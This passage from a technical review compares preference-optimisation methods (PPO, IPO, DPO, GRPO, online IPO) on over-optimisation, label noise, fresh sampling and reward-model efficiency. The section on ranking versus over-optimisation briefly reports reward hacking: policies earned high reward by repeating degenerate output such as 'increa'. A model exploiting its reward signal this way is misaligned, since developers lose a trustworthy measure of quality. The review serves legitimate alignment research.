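A win rate near 60% on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 5 points if the results are independent. With the larger judge, IPO's lead of 11 points on summarisation is 2.3 standard errors, and PPO's lead of 8 points on conversation is 1.6. Chance could easily explain a gap like PPO's. IPO's lead would be fairly convincing if it were the only comparison, but there are 136 pairwise comparisons among seventeen algorithms, and several would show a gap this large by chance.

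IPO's advantage over PPO was 19 points larger on summarisation than on conversation, with a standard error of about 7. This difference between tasks is clearer than the result on either task alone, so the ranking of the two methods probably depends on the task, or on how well each was tuned for it.

The team also estimated that the judge was right only about 70% of the time. Suppose its mistakes are random, and a policy truly beats the starting model in a share t of comparisons. The judge then records a win rate of

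$$0.7\,t + 0.3\,(1-t) = 0.3 + 0.4\,t$$

Random mistakes therefore shrink a true difference to 40% of its size. IPO's 69% on summarisation would correspond to a true win rate of 97.5%, and PPO's 58% would correspond to 70%. The standard error of the true difference would be about 12 points instead of 5.

This model of the judge looks doubtful, though, because it caps the expected win rate at 70%, but GRPO reached 75%. It also implies a true win rate of 97.5% for IPO, which isn't very plausible. The judge's mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern, such as a preference for a certain length or style, which could favour one algorithm over another. Using more prompts wouldn't remove that bias. If the 2B and 7B judges share it, their results don't count as independent evidence.

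#### Which version of IPO?

Spangher and colleagues also don't make clear what kind of IPO they tested. They state that their version of DPO collected new pairs during training, but they don't explain how they obtained IPO's pairs. They list a best IPO run for a rule-based reward as well as for a learned one. Ordinary offline IPO on human labels doesn't use a reward, so the team may have used the reward to label IPO's pairs, or only to choose among finished runs. If they did label the pairs with the learned reward model, IPO could learn that model's errors much as PPO does.

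IPO's weak result on conversation may not describe the standard method. Two of the three best IPO runs, including the one for conversation, are listed with β = 0, while the best run for summarisation had β = 0.5. IPO's usual loss can't take a value of 0, because its target margin of 1/(2β) would be infinite. The study must have used β in some other way, perhaps alongside the separate KL weight that it varied for every algorithm.

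PPO's results also depend on limited tuning. The team varied only the learning rate, the KL weight and the temperature, and not the clipping range or the value model's settings. Temperature controls how random the sampled text is, and PPO's best summarisation run used a temperature of 2. This turns a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% into one with 75% and 25%, so the policy trained on many tokens it would otherwise seldom write.

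#### A ranking, not a measure of over-optimisation

The study compares selected models at one point in training. It doesn't plot an independent measure of quality against KL divergence, so we can't tell whether IPO or PPO had passed its peak. A win rate of 58% could come from a policy that had reached 65% and then declined, or from one that was still improving.

Spangher and colleagues suspect that PPO performed poorly because clipping and a KL penalty together restrained it too much. If so, PPO did worse because it optimised too little, which is the opposite of over-optimisation. They didn't test this, for example by removing one of the two restraints.

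Some of their runs showed reward hacking. The policies earned high rewards while repeating the same output, and one printed summary is just the fragment "increa" repeated. But the paper doesn't attribute this example to a particular algorithm. Choosing runs partly by reward also makes an over-optimised run more likely to be picked to represent its method. ROUGE offers some protection against this, because repeated fragments share few words with a reference text, but it is a better guide for summaries than for open conversation.

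### Maths problems with GRPO in place of PPO

More recent comparisons often replace PPO with GRPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) compared eight methods using the same code, data and model family. PPO wasn't one of the eight, although the code supports it. Li trained Qwen 2.5 chat models on the school maths problems in GSM8K. IPO used pairs of answers generated by the model itself. GRPO sampled four new answers to each problem and had no KL penalty.

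For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, IPO solved 34.5% of the test problems and GRPO solved 32.5%. With 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO solved 58.0% and IPO solved 52.2%. This gap is much larger than the standard deviations across repeated runs, which were 0.6 and 0.2 points. There are no GRPO results for larger models. IPO reached 81.4% with 7 billion parameters, up from a starting accuracy of 75.8%.

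The version of GRPO mattered more than the choice between GRPO and IPO. Two versions that apply clipping or weighting to whole answers instead of individual tokens reached only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, and IPO would have beaten both by a wide margin. A benchmark that tests a single version of each method is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The same applies to PPO, which has many more settings.

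These results don't show which method over-optimises less. Li measured final accuracy on the task the models were trained for, not how quality changed as the models moved away from the reference policy. On three tests of general reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with IPO and GRPO averaged within 0.2 points of the starting model. Neither method damaged general reasoning in these fairly short runs, so the runs can't be used to compare how well the methods prevent such damage.

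### Studies that used both methods on different problems

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested PPO and IPO in separate experiments. They ran PPO with a learned reward model on tasks where the true goal was simple to measure, such as writing the shortest possible response. They ran IPO on a bandit problem in which each action was a sequence of ten tokens and the exact reward was known, and compared it with offline methods that only imitate good responses.

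IPO can lower the probability of bad responses directly, which the imitation methods can't do, and this helped it find better policies in the bandit problem. But that problem had no learned reward to exploit, so IPO's success there can't be compared with PPO's success at producing shorter responses, which was a different task with an imperfect reward model. A later study ran reinforcement learning and IPO on the same language tasks, but it trained IPO on fresh samples, so it tests more than offline IPO.

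Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, used both PPO and IPO to train models to write positive film reviews from noisy preference labels, and a classifier provided the true reward. They were testing a correction for random mistakes in the labels, and they reported IPO and PPO in separate tables. The experiment concerns how well each method copes with wrong labels, which is a different problem from over-optimisation.

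We can see the difference from the effect of random flips on each objective. If each label has a probability ε of being reversed, a true preference probability p becomes

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies every difference in win probability by 1 − 2ε. For IPO, this has the same effect as dividing β by 1 − 2ε. If 40% of labels are flipped, IPO with plenty of data behaves as if β were five times larger, so it stays closer to the reference policy.

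A reward model also learns smaller differences from noisy labels. With 40% of labels flipped, the 88% preference for a response that leads by 2 points appears as 57.6%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.31. PPO then has less reason to move towards the better response. In both cases, evenly spread noise mostly weakens the training signal. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this by combining the loss for the observed label with the loss for its reverse:

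$$L_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Here y_w is the response that the noisy label marks as preferred. Averaged over the label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. The correction assumes that ε is known and that all labels are equally likely to be wrong. It can't remove systematic errors, such as labellers' preference for flattery.

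With limited data, random noise can still do harm, because a few wrong labels may determine whether a rare response appears good or bad. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyse an example with three responses, where the data cover a good response well but contain hardly any comparisons with a bad one. They prove that, at every β, there is a probability of at least 9.9% that a chance label favouring the bad response makes IPO's policy clearly worse than the best one available. DPO fails in the same way. A reward model trained on the same comparisons would be fitted to the same misleading label, but the paper doesn't analyse PPO.

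### Scores collected from different papers

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey, collects published scores for PPO and IPO on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. PPO scores higher than IPO on AlpacaEval 2 (a length-adjusted win rate of 28.4% compared with 24.8%), Arena-Hard (31.2% compared with 26.9%) and GSM8K (74.3% compared with 73.0%). But the survey doesn't identify the experiments behind these figures, so the two methods may have had different data, reward models or amounts of tuning.

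Such differences can easily produce a gap of 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. Rashidinejad and Tian also tested IPO and DPO on Llama 3 models of the same size, using two sources of preference data, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. For the base model, they used the existing responses in each dataset. For the chat version, they sampled new responses to the same prompts and let a reward model choose the best and worst. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

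| Starting model | Preference data | Before training | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, after fine-tuning | HelpSteer2 | 8.0% | 20.1% | 18.5% |
| Base, after fine-tuning | UltraFeedback | 4.8% | 10.6% | 22.5% |
| Chat version | HelpSteer2 | 33.4% | 43.0% | 40.9% |
| Chat version | UltraFeedback | 33.4% | 36.6% | 44.2% |

IPO's score ranges from 10.6% to 43.0% on the same benchmark with models of the same size. It is slightly ahead of DPO with HelpSteer2 and far behind with UltraFeedback. Much of the range comes from the starting model, but the choice of data alone changes IPO's score by about 6 to 10 points. The fine-tuned base models also had different starting scores because the team fine-tuned them on different data.

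Results vary even between similar set-ups. For a Llama 3 base model trained on UltraFeedback, Gorbatovski and colleagues list a score of 14.4% for plain IPO, compared with 10.6% from Rashidinejad and Tian. That difference of nearly 4 points is about as large as the gap between PPO and IPO in Raheja and Pochhi's table.

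## Is the difference due to the loss, the fresh samples or the reward model?

Fresh samples seem to matter most. In experiments that used IPO's loss throughout, policies trained on their own new responses reached higher quality than those trained on a fixed dataset. This is fairly strong evidence about online and offline training, but only indirect evidence about PPO, because no study has moved from PPO to offline IPO one change at a time. Fresh samples don't prevent over-optimisation, because quality still falls after reaching its higher peak.

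| | PPO | Online IPO | Offline IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | reward minus KL penalty | win probability minus KL penalty | win probability minus KL penalty |
| Responses | fresh, from the current policy | fresh, from the current policy | a fixed dataset |
| Source of scores or labels | learned reward model | learned preference model | labels in the dataset |

A preference model reads two responses and predicts how likely a labeller is to prefer the first. Online IPO needs one because nobody has labelled the new responses. Comparing online IPO with PPO therefore mainly tests the objective and its loss, while online and offline IPO differ in both the responses they train on and the source of the labels.

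### The same loss on fresh and fixed responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used IPO's loss for both online and offline training. They left out PPO because its loss needs fresh samples by design and so has no obvious offline version.

The experiments used a preference model with 11 billion parameters as the gold standard. This model relabelled four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data and conversations from Chatbot Arena. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. For the online policies, a proxy preference model first learned from the same labels, then judged pairs of new responses. Each policy and proxy had 770 million parameters. Quality was measured as the win rate against a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts, as judged by the gold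 model.

Under both kinds of training, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Online policies were generally better at the same divergence, and their peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The online policies used one set of hyperparameters, while the offline results included several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, so extra tuning doesn't explain the online advantage. The difference in peak quality holds even if KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare the methods.

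The result is surprising because both kinds of training started from the same labels, and the proxy preference model added its own errors but no new human judgements.

### Why do fresh responses help?

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it covers a wider range of responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and shuffled them into a fixed dataset. Offline training on this dataset did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to online quality. The responses and labels were the same as in the online run, so neither coverage nor the proxy's labels can fully explain the gap. The order matters too, because each comparison in an online run uses responses that the policy is likely to write at that moment. A little shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to be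 perfectly fresh.

Better responses didn't close the gap either. The team sampled pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelled them with the gold model. Policies trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the supervised model. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the supervised model. Offline IPO therefore seems to depend more on how closely the responses resemble what the policy already generates than on how good they are.

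The proxy preference models also judged pairs more accurately than the policies did. They were right on about 70 to 90% of their training pairs, while the offline policies, used as classifiers, reached about 70%. But offline policies that classified pairs more accurately didn't write better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses, though they ranked slightly under half of the original pairs correctly.

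The gap also depends partly on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the better response in each pair instead of using IPO, online training still did better on most datasets, but offline training did slightly better on Chatbot Arena at high divergence. With this loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage could explain most of the gap.

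The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled online data narrowed much more, so coverage may explain more of the difference in large models. All the models were from the older T5 family, so the size of the gap could be quite different in current systems.

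Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples help most when the best responses are rare under the reference policy. They trained PPO to write very short responses, which the reference policy seldom produced. PPO did better when it sampled smaller batches more often, so that each update used more recent responses. When the goal was a response of average length, fresher samples made little difference. In their bandit problem, which had no learned judge, online IPO learned faster than offline IPO and found a better policy.

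### Online IPO and the KL penalty

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* gives a mathematical reason for using fresh samples with IPO. Its algorithm samples two responses from the current policy, y and y′, and asks the preference model for the probability p that y is better. It then minimises

$$p\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+(1-p)\left(h+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 = h^2-\frac{(2p-1)\,h}{\beta}+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

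where h is again the change in the log-odds of y over y′ since the start of training. The minimum is at h = (2p − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1, the target is 5 for a certain preference, 3 for an 80% preference and 0 for a tie. Ordinary IPO aims for 5 on every labelled pair.

As in the derivation of IPO's loss, h = u(y) − u(y′), with u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The gradient of the KL divergence is the average of u(y)∇log π(y) over the policy's own responses. If y and y′ both come from the current policy, the average gradient of h² is exactly four times this. The other term works the same way, and the average gradient of the whole loss is

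$$-\frac{4}{\beta}\,\nabla\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\bar\pi}\,p(y\succ y')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

where π̄ is a frozen copy of the current policy. Each online IPO step therefore raises the policy's win probability against itself, minus a true KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, h² is averaged over the wrong responses, which is why the offline loss can miss a shift towards responses outside the data. Online, those responses would appear in the samples, and the loss would penalise the shift.

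#### Playing against itself

Online training also changes the opponents. Offline IPO looks for a policy that does well against a fixed set of responses, whereas online IPO stops changing only when

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\pi)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy now appears on both sides. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy, try to win comparisons and incur a KL penalty for moving away from the reference. At the equilibrium, neither player can do better if only that player changes policy.

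In an earlier example, response X beat both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y always beat Z. Suppose the reference policy produces all three equally often and β is 0.05. If the three are also equally common as opponents, offline IPO produces Y about 96% of the time because of its wins over Z. In the online game, Z almost disappears, so Y loses this advantage. The equilibrium policy produces X about 54% of the time and Y about 46%.

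The variant IPO-MD samples responses from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, in proportion to π^(1−w) π_ref^w. At w = 0, IPO-MD is the same as online IPO, and a larger w keeps the samples closer to the reference. The mixture it converges to is the Nash equilibrium of the same game with the KL coefficient β divided by 1 − w, so w = 0.25 corresponds to a coefficient a third larger.

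When preferences form a cycle, repeated IPO can oscillate instead of settling at an equilibrium. To prevent this, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, first update the policy provisionally, then use comparisons with the provisional policy to decide the actual update. They prove that, with one adjustable number per response, the policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Random noise in the updates leaves some final error, which grows as β gets smaller. A systematic mistake in the preference model would move the equilibrium itself.

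#### Win rates against DPO and reinforcement learning

The team behind online IPO tested it on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter policy. The reward and preference models had 3 billion parameters and learned from 92,820 comparisons of Reddit summaries, but the policies summarised news articles. Google's PaLM 2 judged the summaries. All the methods in the table trained on fresh samples:

| Method | Win rate against online DPO | Win rate against the reinforcement learning baseline |
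|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | – | 72.7% |

The reinforcement learning baseline used a policy gradient with a KL penalty, which is simpler than PPO and lacks its clipping. Model selection also favoured the other methods. The team settled on the baseline after comparing it with the supervised model at 10,000 steps, then searched the other methods' checkpoints, up to 30,000 steps, for the ones that beat this baseline most often. The 79% win rate is therefore weak evidence of how online IPO would do against a well-tuned PPO.

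The result against online DPO is better evidence that the loss matters, because both methods used fresh samples, the same preference model and the same selection procedure. The standard deviation across repeated runs was 3.8 points, well below IPO's lead. But the experiment covered one task with one small policy. It also compared the best checkpoints and did not track quality against KL divergence, so it doesn't show which loss over-optimises less.

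### A learned judge again

Offline IPO has no learned reward or preference model for the policy to exploit. Online IPO loses this advantage because its preference model has to extrapolate to new responses, as PPO's reward model does. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the proxy preference model agreed less and less with the gold model as the policy moved away from the original data, which partly explains why quality eventually fell.

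IPO's bounded reward limits how much the policy can gain from a mistaken judgement, but if the preference model learns that longer answers nearly always win, online IPO will still make answers longer. Some of PPO's protections against the same weakness could carry over to online IPO, such as behaviour-supported regularisation, which steers the policy away from text unlike the reward model's training data.

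### When PPO beat direct methods

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared tuned PPO with DPO and with iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects and labels new responses from the latest policy. They didn't train IPO. PPO won most of the comparisons:

| Test | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
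| Safety data: share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data: helpfulness relative to an existing model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, fresh samples closed about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared the answers directly, PPO beat DPO by 42% to 30%, with the rest tied, and beat iterative DPO by 36% to 28%. This is evidence that fresh samples matter, although iterative DPO also used a learned reward model to label them.

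On the safety data, DPO's results depended heavily on how well its starting policy matched its preference dataset. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. First fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe responses raised the figure to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without this step.

The programming results also suggest that the loss is responsible. Test cases decided whether each program was correct, so the labels were nearly perfect, yet iterative DPO still did worse than the supervised model. However, not all of the data were fresh, because the preferred program came from the dataset when all five of the model's attempts at an introductory problem failed. IPO might also have done better than DPO, because a passing program is always preferred to a failing one, and DPO's KL penalty works badly when preferences are unanimous.

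#### Responses outside the data

Xu and colleagues also prove that DPO's loss can have solutions that PPO's objective rules out. In their example, as in the earlier one for IPO, the data compare only two of three responses, so a policy that gives the third 90% of the time can still minimise the loss. Unlike in the IPO example, the reference policy never gives the third response, so the KL penalty in PPO's objective rules out any policy that does.

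This difference disappears in a language model, which gives every response some probability. Any policy π that minimises DPO's loss is therefore also the RLHF optimum for the reward function β log(π/π_ref), which fits the pairs equally well, so the result depends on which solution training finds.

In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO misjudged responses outside the data and raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also scored some of these responses too highly, but the KL penalty on PPO's own samples kept their probabilities low.

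#### PPO needs careful tuning

Xu and colleagues' basic version of PPO, with a batch size of 64, solved only 18.0% of the introductory programming problems, less than half as many as the supervised model. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised this to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference policy slowly follow the current policy brought it to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same three changes together raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718.

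The programming reward came from test cases, so unstable training probably caused the poor early results, rather than an exploited reward model. A badly tuned PPO run can therefore look over-optimised if a study reports only its final quality. This is especially concerning in comparisons that did little tuning of PPO, such as the one that used Gemma models.

### When does a separate reward model help?

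It isn't obvious why a reward model's scores for new responses should help if the model learns only from the existing labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) attributes the benefit to a gap between generation and verification, meaning that judging a response can be easier than writing a good one. When it is, a fairly simple reward model can learn what makes a response good, and training only has to search among the policies that are best under some simple reward. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that preference models judged pairs better than policies of the same size did.

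Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analysed when each approach should win. They compared two-stage RLHF with DPO, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measured success by the true reward minus a KL penalty. The answer depends on whether each network can represent what it needs to learn:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
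|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | either can win |

When only the policy is too limited, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO fits the limited policy directly to the preference data, and the policy that fits best may not have the highest reward. Shi and colleagues give an example where fresh samples don't fix this, and online DPO does no better than offline DPO. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises a permanently wrong reward, whereas DPO can still find the optimal policy.

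If both are equally limited, offline DPO and RLHF give the same result, but online DPO can beat both. RLHF here uses a reward model trained once, on responses from the reference policy, while online DPO collects correct labels for the current policy's responses. Online DPO's advantage therefore comes from new labels, which online IPO doesn't get if its preference model is trained only on old ones.

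#### Limited data

With limited data, a separate reward model has another advantage. It scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose one token at a time. The value of a token under the optimal policy is

$$q(y_t)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{r/\beta}$$

where the average is over the ways in which the reference policy might finish the response. Even if the reward depends on something simple, such as whether the final answer is correct, the policy has to learn how every earlier token affects the chance of getting there.

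Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens. Suppose the model has d features, of which only k affect the part of the reward that it still has to learn. With n preference pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink like (k log d)/n, but DPO's shrinks only like d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, while d is 1,000. The reward model gets this advantage only when it is fitted with a method designed to find a few relevant features.

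*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF and DPO using simpler, linear models. If the reward has d_R parameters, the policy has d_P and there are n samples, the estimation error shrinks like √(d_R/n) for RLHF and, with a suitable β, like √(d_P/n) for DPO. When the policy has 100 times as many parameters as the reward, DPO would therefore need about 100 times as much data as RLHF for the same guarantee. If the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF keeps a constant error however much data it has. DPO's corresponding error is proportional to β, so developers can reduce it by lowering β as they collect more data.

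Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 models with 774 million parameters. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, but worse when they restricted the reward model instead. With 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, separate reward models predicted preferences better than DPO's implied rewards, especially when data were scarce.

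These theorems are about DPO, but the argument about tokens should also apply to IPO, whose policy also has to learn how each token affects the finished response. The theorems don't show which method over-optimises less, because a reward model that learns efficiently from few pairs may still badly overrate a few rare responses, and strong optimisation will push the policy towards them.
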